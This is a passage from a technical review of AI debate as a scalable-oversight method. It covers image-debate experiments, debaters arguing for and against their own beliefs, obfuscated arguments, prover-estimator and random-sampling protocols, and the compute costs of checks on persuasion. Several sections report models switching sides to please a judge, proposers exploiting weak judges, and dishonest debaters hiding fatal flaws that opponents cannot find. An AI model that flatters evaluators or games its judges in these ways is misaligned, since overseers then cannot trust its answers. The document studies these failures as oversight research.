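When the critic named its class first, judge accuracy fell to about 58%, slightly below the frozen judge's accuracy with random cells. The payoffs would lead to this result if the critic often named the same class as the proposer. Having the critic name the rival class last restored most of the judge's accuracy. The researchers recommend that rule for more realistic debates, but the pure critic did better on both measures in this test, so their recommendation rests more on the argument about incentives than on the results.

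Knowing who revealed each cell gained the judge 5.3 points with a pure critic and two turns, and 11.5 points with four turns. This gain doesn't necessarily show that the judge made good use of the contest, because a judge that doesn't know the proposer's class can also use this information to guess the class, which isn't an advantage of debate.

The researchers therefore repeated the training with judges that did know the named class. Judge accuracy and selection accuracy then became practically equal, because the judge had learned to adopt the proposer's answer almost every time. This did not make the proposer careless. A false class still scored badly whenever the cells let the judge catch it, so naming the true class usually paid better. These are the selection accuracies:

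| Protocol | MNIST | MNIST, shuffled control | FashionMNIST, whitened | FashionMNIST, whitened, shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | | 75.5% | |
| Pure critic, two turns | 93.4% | 94.1% | 75.4% | 75.9% |
| Rival named first, two turns | 94.0% | 93.3% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Rival named last, two turns | 94.1% | 93.8% | 75.5% | 75.3% |
| Four turns, all three rules | 88.3–88.9% | 87.6–88.1% | 65.5–67.5% | 66.0–67.8% |

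Debate no longer had a clear advantage over consultancy, and most of the benefit of knowing who revealed what disappeared. The best debate result on whitened clothing pictures was 0.8 points above consultancy. With 10,000 test pictures, sampling error alone is about 0.4 points for each figure, and separate training runs add more variation, so the lead could easily be chance. In a smaller run on CIFAR-10, two-turn debate led consultancy by 46.0% to 44.9%, a difference the researchers also consider insignificant.

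On whitened clothing images, the strongest consultant reached 50.6% against the frozen judge and 75.5% against the trained one. Training the judge seems to have removed most of the weaknesses that the opponent had kept from being exploited, which fits the view that the opponent restrains hacking. However, the comparison exaggerates the improvement because the consultant searched all 58,905 sets of cells against the frozen judge but sampled only 1,296 against the trained one. The smaller search also restrains hacking.

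Four-turn debate did worse than two-turn debate almost everywhere, and the researchers found no clear explanation. Equal search budgets may be part of the reason, because the same 1,296 evaluations cover 2.2% of a consultant's options, 0.37% of possible two-turn games and 0.09% of possible four-turn games. Players in the longer game therefore choose from a much smaller share of the possibilities. When the program searched every possibility against the frozen judge, two and four turns gave almost identical selection accuracy.

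Another way of training the judge failed. The researchers asked it whether the proposer's class was correct, instead of asking it to classify the picture. The judges' training error fell steadily, but the proposer's accuracy ended at about 10%, which is chance, for ten of the 13 judges and at no more than 20.4% for the other three. A plausible explanation is that the judge learned to reject every claim. If all claims get the same low score, naming the true class doesn't raise the proposer's score, so the proposer is usually wrong and the judge is usually right to reject its claim.

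The language experiments with frozen judges often ask for this kind of verdict. A frozen judge can't learn to reject everything because it isn't being trained, but it might if it were updated on its verdicts. The researchers recommend asking for a probability for each possible answer instead. They don't know how to do this when the answer is free text, or even when it is one of a thousand integers.

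### What pictures cannot show about language

A player in this game can choose genuine cells that mislead but, unlike the prosecutors in the Old Bailey experiment, can't invent any. The game therefore doesn't test whether an opponent could do more than limit misleading selection by also exposing fabrications.

Random evidence is also unusually helpful in pictures, so the consultant that selects nothing is hard to beat. Random lines from a book would seldom help anyone answer a specific question about it, and people who each read a few might lean toward the wrong answer on average. Without a good unoptimized baseline, debate's steady performance as players grow stronger could be much more valuable than it was here. It is unclear what base distribution a language quantilizer should use. *my personal research agenda version 1* points out that each token (a word or piece of a word) a trained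 model writes differs slightly from what a person would write, so the probability that a person would have written the whole text falls exponentially with its length.

Cells also cannot convey reasoning. An argument can reduce the reasoning the judge has to do, for example by identifying the one step of a proof that fails. The researchers suspect that debate helps most when the judge lacks computing power rather than evidence, but their game mainly limits evidence. They tested a very simple form of argument by letting the players attach a one-bit signal (0 or 1) to each cell. The judge responded to these signals, but the proposer mostly used them to repeat the class it had already named, and accuracy hardly changed.

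Computing the moves also avoids the problem of learning to play well. Language models have to learn through training, during which the two sides can keep adapting to each other without reaching stable strategies. In tic-tac-toe experiments, *my personal research agenda version 1* found that training was most stable when players practiced against the strongest of their earlier versions, but storing many earlier versions of a large language model would be expensive.

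The judges were small networks, and the researchers acknowledge that more capable ones might make better use of a debate. Some evidence from language models supports this. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate improved on consultancy only once the judge was capable enough.

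## When one side is easier to argue than the other

The image experiment gave every protocol the same amount of search. With language models, equal compute does less to make the comparison fair. A model may argue better for an answer it already accepts, the judge may favor one side, and some false arguments take far more work to refute than to write. Any of these can change the margin even if both sides have the same tokens and training.

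### Arguing for and against a model's own beliefs

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which preceded the group's study of human judges, tested how a model's opinions affect its arguments. The researchers collected 300 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. To find out what each model believed, they asked it every question five times, took the most common answer, and then asked again in different words. They dropped every question on which rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145. "Belief" here means only a stable answer, and the researchers consider this measure relatively weak.

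Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then argued before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. Some debates were simultaneous, and others were sequential, with the second debater reading the first one's argument before replying. The models also argued alone, as consultants.

Before each sequential debate or consultancy, one model chose which side to defend. Its prompt described a judge likely to disagree with the model's own belief. For example, a model that put duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely switched when the prompt did not describe the judge (p < 0.0001 for the difference). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often as consultants, and the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates,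 so having an opponent does not reliably discourage switching.

If a policy can choose its answer, an opposite-argument reward would encourage the same behavior. With the earlier example of a judge who leans 0.70 toward $A$ and ignores both arguments, choosing $A$ earns 0.40 and choosing $B$ earns −0.40. A trainer could instead reward only the changes in the judge's confidence:

$$\big[J(A \mid x_A) - J(A)\big] - \big[J(B \mid x_B) - J(B)\big].$$

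Here $J(A)$ and $J(B)$ are the judge's opinions before reading anything. In the example, this reward is zero for either choice. But it also discards what the judge correctly knew. If the judge starts at 0.95 for a true answer, an argument for that answer can raise the judge's confidence by only 0.05, while a clever argument for the false answer can raise it by much more. Hiding the judge's identity from the policy would be simpler, but a policy that trains against one frozen judge can learn the judge's leanings from the rewards.

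Speaking second seemed to help. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, so without bias the second debater should win about 145. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won significantly more than that. Carro and colleagues attribute this to the second debater having an extra chance to attack and a last word that goes unanswered.

The design allows another explanation, however. The first debater had chosen its side, often to please the judge described in its prompt, while the real judge was told to be objective. The second debater got the other side, which was often the one the models believed. If the real judge shared that belief, the second debater would have had an advantage regardless of speaking order. In the detective-story debates with human judges described earlier, the first speaker had the advantage, so trainers cannot assume that the same correction for speaking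 order will always work.

Speaking order matters in an opposite-argument check when one judge reads both arguments, but not when a fresh judge reads each one alone. If arguing for $A$ second raises the judge's confidence in $A$ from 0.50 to 0.60, confidence in $B$ falls to 0.40 and the margin goes from 0 to 0.20. With simultaneous arguments, a trainer can show the same text in both orders and average the results. A sequential debate has to be run again with the order reversed, because each reply depends on what came before.

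In experiments by Carro and colleagues, all four models were more persuasive when they defended the side they believed, both in debates and as consultants. The researchers measured persuasiveness in the debates with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. They see the result as support for the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

This support is limited because the questions had no correct answers and nobody measured the judge's own beliefs. Language models share many moral views, so the judge probably often preferred the side the debater believed. When different models debated the same question, the judge picked the same side about 85% of the time (the minimum possible is 50%). A cleaner test would use questions on which two debaters disagree, and check whether each answer does better when the model that believes it argues for it.

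If a model argues more persuasively for answers it believes, this shifts the margin toward those answers, whether or not they are true. Suppose that believing an answer lets an advocate raise the judge's confidence by an extra 0.15. On a question where both answers are otherwise equally easy to defend, the margin will favor the model's belief by 0.15. This helps when the model is right, but the check is supposed to catch cases where it is wrong.

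However, GPT-5-chat more often rated the argument against a model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence than the argument for it (p < 0.0001 for each). It compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, without being told which was which. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with people, who find lying effortful and often tell more elaborate stories when they lie, but they say it is unclear whether this applies to AI. Less popular positions may also just need more explanation.

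The margin therefore depends on what the trainer asks the judge. It would tend to favor the model's belief if the judge picks the answer it thinks is right, but it could favor the answer the model rejects if the judge rates clarity or evidence.

### Forced advocacy

An opposite-argument check requires a case for each answer, so the model usually has to defend one that it rejects. It may argue that side badly even when it isn't trying to cheat. Honesty training may lead it to hedge, concede points or leave out misleading evidence that would have been persuasive. Carro and colleagues explicitly forbade their debaters from conceding.

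In the first section's invented example, the model argued equally hard for both answers, and the false answer $A$ had a margin of 0.05. Suppose instead that the model believes $A$ and argues half-heartedly for $B$, raising the judge's confidence to only 0.60 instead of 0.85. The margin rises to 0.30, although the case for $A$ is no better. If $A$ were true, the same reluctance would only enlarge a margin that should be positive anyway, so forced advocacy does the most harm when the model is confidently wrong.

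One remedy is to compare only speeches for the same answer during training, as in the hidden-story experiment. This removes any incentive to argue badly, but the model may still miss the best arguments for a view it rejects. Another is to assign each answer to a model that believes it. This usually requires different models, and differences in skill may then outweigh differences in belief. In the simultaneous debates, o3 won 61% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

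Researchers have also let models choose their side. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on reading, mathematics, programming, logic and image tasks. When the researchers assigned the answers, debate outperformed consultancy on every task. In an "open" version, a model chose which answer to defend, and in debates its opponent defended the other. In this version, judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

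The experiment with described judges shows that choosing an answer does not necessarily mean believing it. Later work has separated choice from belief in different ways. Carro and colleagues measured beliefs before the debates. The DeepMind mathematics experiment let the proposer give its own answer instead of defending an assigned one, but the critic still had to attack solutions that it would otherwise accept.

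### Flaws that neither side can find

One side of a debate can be much easier to argue than the other, even when the debaters have equal skill and conviction. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe an experiment in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

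Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would need to be able to factor the number to reliably say which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart.

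They also give a general recipe in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim $P$. The debater picks some unrelated claim $Q$ whose truth neither side knows, and replaces $P$ with two subclaims:

1. $Q$ implies $P$.
2. If $Q$ implies $P$, then $P$ is true.

Together, these two subclaims imply $P$. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. Since $P$ is false, the first subclaim is false when $Q$ is true, and the second is false when $Q$ is false. So exactly one subclaim is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether $Q$ is true.

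The debater can split both subclaims again in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 subclaims and exactly one is false. In a debate that follows a single branch, the dishonest debater has to write only ten splits. An opponent who chooses branches at random will reach the false subclaim once in 1,024 debates on average, and would need about 710 debates for an even chance of finding it. Finding the flaw therefore takes hundreds of times as much work as presenting the argument.

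A critic with the same weights as the proposer does not help, because neither copy can find the flaw. The critic can object only that each subclaim has about a 0.1% chance of being false, and a dishonest critic can make the same objection to a long argument that is entirely correct. Dismissing the objection therefore leaves false answers rewarded, while accepting it takes reward away from true ones. An opposite-argument check helps only if the judge can recognize the case for the true answer as better.

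Honest arguments can be fragile too. Barnes and Christiano show honest physics arguments that had more than 20 steps and still left out much of the argument. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a step to favor the honest side. If an argument depends on 30 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, the whole argument has a 74% chance of being right. At 96% per step, the chance falls to 29%.

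Barnes and Christiano did not systematically test whether other experts could find the hidden flaws, so it remains unclear how often a capable opponent would lose to such arguments. They concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough to search for flaws, or when it would fail only if it had many of them. Later protocols have tried both approaches.

### Writing out every step

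*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* takes the first approach. "Doubly-efficient" means that the honest side should need little more computation than solving the problem takes, and that the number of human judgments should stay fixed however long the computation is. A person checking an entire legal contract, for instance, might have to read only a few sentences.

In the basic form of the debate, one debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, the other points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the person checks that step. Because every step is written out, a dishonest debater can't use a summary to hide a flaw, and an opponent can check 1,024 steps with about as much effort as it took to write them. The proofs also hold when human judgments vary at random.

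This method works only if the debater can write the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a model may reach an answer through a short computation, even though a version humans could check would be far too long to produce. For a large software change, the model would have to document why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The method makes arguing take as much work as checking, but both then take a lot of work.

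### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) take the second route in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Guan and Hou tried to train, the opponent (the estimator) only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw. Before the debate moves on to one of the subclaims, the prover says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error and whether the prover got its direction right.

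Suppose a false claim depends on 100 subclaims all being true, and one of them is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator can treat each subclaim as equally likely to be the false one, giving each a 99% chance of being true while still calling the main claim false. The prover will most likely pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by only 0.01. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.0001. The obfuscated argument therefore earns almost nothing.

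The estimator must also be consistent. In each round, its new estimates are compared with its previous estimate for the claim under discussion, and at the end a person judges the remaining question. The possible reward grows with each round, so an honest prover who loses early can recover all its earlier losses once the estimator contradicts itself or the person's judgment contradicts its estimate.

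A dishonest estimator could use the same tactic against a true argument with 100 subclaims by claiming that one of them must be wrong. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of changing. Here $\rho$ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. An argument that needs all 100 subclaims has $\rho = 100$. If a conclusion needs the support of a majority of studies and two thirds support it, $\rho$ is about 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

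The proof also assumes that the honest prover can correctly answer every subclaim it raises. If a true answer has no stable argument, the prover will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, but using the outcome as a training reward could teach a policy to prefer answers with many independent lines of support over correct answers that depend on a delicate chain of reasoning. Most mathematical proofs depend on such chains, so for mathematics they suggest using a proof checker such as Lean.

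### Sampling subclaims at random

A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), requires less from the opponent. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob, the opponent, can win immediately by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities based on how much the conclusion depends on each one, and the process repeats. He doesn't need to know, or even estimate, where the flaw is.

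If Alice's original claim is false, the chance of exposing her is at least $1/\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of times they split a claim. Applying this formula to arguments with 99 subclaims gives:

| What the conclusion requires | False subclaims needed to overturn it | Chance that one random pick finds one | Average number of debates to expose a lie after three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority, and Alice says 66 are true | 17 | 26% | 59 |
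| A majority, and Alice says 50 are true | 1 | 2% | 125,000 |
| All 99 | 1 | 1% | 970,299 |

The last column assumes that Alice hides as few errors as possible at every level. Rules that limit $\rho$ can exclude the second and third kinds of argument before anyone searches them.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only obtain human judgments and has no information about how people reach them. This applies even if Bob is honest and sees the whole tree of subclaims. A better critic therefore can't always find a flaw with little computation, and a trainer may have to reject fragile arguments or run a much longer search. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single prover convinces a verifier without an opponent, which avoids the need to match two debaters.

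### What the proofs leave open for trained models

The proof for prover-estimator debate shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to train one in practice. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its errors, which requires the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run this procedure. Ordinary training would have to find a similar strategy from rewards alone.

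Also, the estimator's effort is comparable to the prover's only when each claim has few subclaims. The proven upper limit on the estimator's computation grows in proportion to $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims, apart from smaller factors. This is 64 for two subclaims, but about a billion for ten. An argument based on the majority of 99 studies is stable, but the proof gives no useful limit on the computation needed to estimate all 99 together. Estimators that need less computation may exist, and Li and colleagues avoid this particular computation by having Bob sample subclaims instead.

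An earlier version of the prover-estimator proof defined stability incorrectly, and three later co-authors found and fixed the error. The corrected guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the estimator may still lose on some of them. The guarantee also depends on the estimator adapting to whatever strategy the prover uses. Li and colleagues' guarantee is stronger because it holds on each question and honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

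Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update so that it can keep up with the prover. Guan and Hou updated it five times per prover update, but their training runs were unsuccessful. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters also failed to improve steadily. The debates were short and contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so the protocol's defense against obfuscation remains untested.

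The main proofs also assume that the person answers the smallest questions correctly, apart from random variation in some versions. They limit the work needed to find a flaw, but they do not rule out a debater persuading the judge that a false step is true.

### Matching effort in practice

Using the same weights for both sides gives them the same general knowledge and skill. But the model may still be better at defending what it believes than what it rejects, and both copies may miss the same flaw. Using different models may reduce the first problem but introduces differences in skill.

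When two models debate, swapping sides corrects for those differences but does not remove the advantage of an answer that is easier to defend. Swapping the order of speeches corrects for a judge's preference for the first or last speaker, but it doubles the judging and, in sequential debates, the writing.

Equal token budgets prevent one side from winning just by writing more, but the two sides may need different amounts of space. A debater can claim in one sentence that 100 steps are correct, while the opponent may need a page to explain what is wrong with one of them. Unequal budgets can work better, as when the DeepMind researchers put a word limit on the critic alone. Equal search budgets, as in the image experiment, have a similar problem, because the same amount of search may improve one side's case much more than the other's.

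A trainer could check for a remaining imbalance by doubling one side's budget and seeing whether the margin changes. If a longer search for arguments for $B$ greatly reduces $A$'s lead, the original search was too short. The test can miss an obfuscated argument, though. If one of the argument's 1,024 steps is false, checking 20 random steps instead of 10 raises the chance of finding it only from about 1% to 2%, so the margin would barely change.

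## What the extra evaluation costs and what it buys

Every check on persuasion needs more model calls than a one-sided reward, but researchers usually report only how a check affects accuracy. The extra calls are easy to count, and two 2026 experiments help show what they add. One lists prices, and the other compares long debates with much cheaper alternatives.

### Counting the calls

Suppose the judge gives eight separate verdicts on whatever it reads, as in the DeepMind experiment. A one-sided reward takes nine calls per solution, one to write it and eight to judge it. The opposite-argument check needs another argument and eight verdicts on it, for a total of 18 calls. The re-judgment check also adds a text, but the judge reads both texts together and gives only eight verdicts, so the total is 10.

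The totals grow quickly if the trainer searches for strong arguments, because the judge has to score every candidate:

| Check | Texts written | Verdicts | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided reward | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Re-judgment check | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Opposite-argument check | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Re-judgment check, most damaging of 10 critiques | 11 | 80 | 91 |
| Opposite-argument check, best of 10 arguments per answer | 20 | 160 | 180 |
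| Re-judgment check, 10 critiques and 10 rebuttals to each | 111 | 800 | 911 |

In the opposite-argument check, neither argument depends on the other, so the total computation is the sum of the two searches. Adding replies multiplies the computation, because every critique needs its own set of rebuttals.

Reinforcement learning multiplies these numbers again because it compares several solutions to the same problem. Eight solutions take 72 calls with a one-sided reward and 80 with one critique each. Training the critic as well by drawing eight critiques of each solution would take 584 calls per problem. Kenton and colleagues avoided this by branching at only one randomly chosen turn. With eight branches, a problem used to train solutions takes 80 calls, and one used to train critiques takes 73 (one solution, eight critiques and 64 verdicts). Each kind comes up half the time, so training takes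 about 153 calls for each group of eight solutions that the policy learns from. That is roughly twice as many as with the one-sided reward, before counting the extra steps that a lower learning rate requires.

Calls also differ in price, since a long solution from a large model costs far more than a one-word verdict from a small one. If developers use only the proposer's answer after training, they pay for the check only during training.

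### A game tree with 52,500 calls

Arcadia Alignment built a tree of possible debates for each question to calculate what would happen if either player became stronger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 calls and cost around $500 per question. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results for about $3 per question. It was cheap because it answered only "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" was the score.

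Rebuttals account for 95% of the calls. Without them, the tree would need 2,550 calls and cost roughly $25 at the same average price. At about a cent per call, adding one critique to each of 100,000 solutions in a training run would cost about $1,000. The tree is expensive because it measures many strengths of play at once, which training doesn't require.

The calculation uses nested best-of-N. Best-of-N draws $n$ items at random from a pool of $N$, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the items have ranks from 1 (lowest) to $N$ (highest), the chance of keeping the item with rank $r$ is

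$$P_{n,N}(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above $r$, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. In a pool of 50, the top item has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty.

"Nested" means that the critic's selection happens inside the proposer's. For each solution $a$, the program ranks the $M$ critiques from least to most damaging, written $c_1$ to $c_M$. A critic that keeps the most damaging of $m$ draws gives the solution an expected score of

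$$v_m(a) = \sum_{s=1}^{M} P_{m,M}(s)\, J(a, c_s),$$

where $J(a, c_s)$ is the judge's confidence in the solution after reading the critique. The program then ranks the solutions by $v_m(a)$ and applies the same formula to them. The proposer's accuracy is the total probability of selecting a right solution.

Suppose a problem has one wrong and one right solution, each with a weak and a strong critique. The wrong solution scores 0.95 after the weak critique and 0.45 after the strong one, and the right solution scores 0.70 and 0.60. With one draw, the critic is equally likely to pick either critique, so the wrong solution averages 0.70 and the right one 0.65. With two draws, the critic finds the stronger critique 75% of the time, so the averages become 0.575 and 0.625, and the right solution scores higher. A proposer that also gets two draws would choose correctly 75% of the time, compared with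 25% if the critic had only one draw.

Once the judge has scored the whole tree, the program can try any values of $n$ and $m$ without another model call.

### What the critic added to the tree

The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (proofs in the Lean language). Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet solved in more than 5% but at most 60% of attempts, so there was room to improve.

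When solutions were selected by the judge's score alone, going from one draw to twenty raised accuracy on the visual puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming questions, the judge's approval rose but accuracy fell. Adding a critic prevented this decline, and on both the programming and the Lean questions it lowered the judge's approval and raised accuracy. Rebuttals further raised accuracy on programming and puzzles, but on the Lean proofs they raised the judge's approval and lowered accuracy.

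A debate also uses more text than a single solution, and models often do better when they write more before answering. To control for this, Arcadia Alignment generated new solutions with a thinking budget equal to the length of the longest full debate. Accuracy improved on all three tasks, though debate was still better on programming and puzzles. Extra thinking was better on the Lean proofs. On two of the three tasks, selecting solutions by the judge's score still lowered accuracy, so a proposer that thinks longer can still exploit the judge.

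The control matches the length of one debate, so it rules out the explanation that debate is merely a longer answer. But each solution's score in the tree depends on 50 critiques, and the control doesn't show that critiques are the best use of that compute.

Making the critic stronger, by choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of averaging over all ten, changed accuracy by less than the margin of error on every task. Results for individual questions varied more. The stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming questions because it was more likely to work out a genuine counterexample, and it hurt on one question where no critic could find a counterexample.

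The tree could easily have missed a modest benefit. As selection becomes stronger, the estimates depend on fewer samples. At 20 draws from a pool of 50, the selection probabilities are so uneven that the accuracy estimate is about as noisy as an average over five solutions. At ten draws, the effective sample is about ten critiques. Arcadia Alignment therefore calls the evidence inconclusive. Adding a critic had also brought accuracy close to its ceiling on some tasks, so a better critic had little room to improve it.

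### One critique or a whole debate

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested stronger models as debaters and weaker ones from the same family as judges. Their critic could agree or disagree with the solution, whereas Arcadia Alignment's prompt forbade the critic to concede. The original five pairings covered programming and visual logic. In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added three for mathematics, and debate then beat consultancy in five of the eight. These are the macro-F1 scores, with the judge reading progressively more from left to right except that consultancy has no critic:

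| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
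| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the three original pairings where debate helped, a single critique and a full debate led to the same verdict on 94 to 99% of questions. A trainer who only wants accurate labels can therefore skip the rebuttals, which accounted for most of the computation in Arcadia Alignment's tree. Rebuttals might still be worth including in training, and they helped the weakened judge in the DeepMind experiment.

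Consultancy is a weak baseline on the mathematics questions because letting the proposer defend its solution made all three judges less accurate than showing them the solution alone. Compared with showing the solution alone, which takes less compute, full debate improved macro-F1 by 4.9 points or more in only four of the eight pairings. In the other four, it gained at most one point. In the gpt-oss pairing in mathematics, debate beat consultancy, but the judge did slightly better with the solution alone.

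A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to macro-F1 because it can favor a judge who accepts and rejects about equally often, even if the verdicts are random. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, on which debate beat consultancy by 2.5 to 10.9 points in the five successful pairings. They also calculated Rad and colleagues' $J$, the share of correct solutions accepted minus the share of incorrect solutions accepted. $J$ was significantly higher with debate in all five pairings.

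*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares judging a solution alone with judging the same solution alongside one critique. With the critique, the larger Qwen judge's acceptance rate fell by 35.0 percentage points for wrong programs and rose by 1.8 points for right ones, so $J$ rose by about 0.37. For the Gemini judge, $J$ rose by 0.33. Opus 4.5 had been rejecting too many right solutions. The critique raised its acceptance rate by 33.3 points for right solutions and 8.5 points for wrong ones, so $J$ rose by 0.25. In the two pairings where debate did not help, $J$ changed by no more than 0.04 in either direction.

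### When a critique is worth paying for

Debate helped in the pairings where the critic classified solutions better than the judge did when reading the solution alone. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic had no meaningful lead over the judge. Models are usually better at checking solutions than at writing them, but this gap did not predict where debate helped. The debater model was better at checking in all five original pairings, where it solved roughly 60 to 74% of the problems and classified 76 to 91% of solutions correctly.

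The judge also had to check the critic's claims. One programming task asked for a rooted tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The proposed program ruled out only sums below $n$, but the smallest possible sum is $2n-1$, which occurs when all the other nodes are children of the root. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a failing case. The judge then derived the minimum itself, tried $n=3$ and $s=3$, found that no sum below 5 was possible, and rejected the program.

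On another task, the program printed the wrong answer when $n=0$. The critic identified this error, but the gpt-oss-20B judge rejected the objection with high confidence, without checking it against the code. The judge wrote a table that incorrectly listed zero as a case the program handled separately.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports how often judges did their own checking before reaching a correct verdict. In the three successful pairings, they did so 78–100% of the time across all formats. With a critic, the rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31% for the gpt-oss judge and from 61–67% to 25–53% for the smallest Qwen judge.

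That review covers only correct verdicts, so it can't show how well judges resist a mistaken critic. Other evidence suggests they often don't. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, normally the share of right solutions it accepts, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Some of that drop occurs because the questions critics get wrong are harder. Still, Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably just endorsing the critic's verdict much of the time. That works well when the critic is free to agree, but it would be dangerous if training rewarded the critic for every rejection.

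They recommend an audit before anyone relies on debate for labels. As Elasky and colleagues describe it, developers would:

1. Collect a small sample of the intended tasks with known answers.
2. Compare how well the critic and the judge classify solutions, with the judge reading each solution alone.
3. Run short debates and read the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

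If the critic has no lead or the judge only summarizes the critic's output, more rebuttals are unlikely to help. The audit takes few resources, but a small sample can reveal only a large lead. With around 975 programming problems, the tests could reliably detect differences in macro-F1 only above about 3 to 5 points. With 100, the threshold would be roughly 10 to 14 points. An audit before training is also weak evidence about a critic that training later changes, so developers would need to repeat it on versions of the critic from later in the run. It would make sense to include cases where the critic is wrong.

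A developer could also spend the money on a better judge. On the programming task, replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model raised the judge's score on solutions alone from 0.661 to 0.801, but barely changed its score with one critique, from 0.846 to 0.847. The larger judge cut debate's lead over consultancy from 14.0 to 3.3 points. A simpler prompt, without instructions to be suspicious, raised the smaller judge's score on solutions alone to 0.746 at no extra cost. Developers exhaust these alternatives when the policy is already the strongest model available, which is when they would most want a critic.

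### How little the judge has to read

In Arcadia Alignment's tree, judging accounted for less than 1% of the cost. If people were the judges, judging would be the largest expense. At five minutes per debate, the 50,000 debates for a single question would take more than 4,000 hours. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a debate a judge needs to read.

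They define Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays perfectly. The question is a string of $n$ bits, and the answer is the value of a yes-or-no function $f$. Suppose a circuit with $s$ simple logic gates can compute $f$. Then

$$\text{DQC}(f) \le \log_2 s + 3.$$

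The proof describes a debate that achieves this. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or to the final output if it contradicts Alice's answer. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and then the gate's output and two inputs. Bob wins if the judge finds an error, so he can't win if Alice computed everything correctly.

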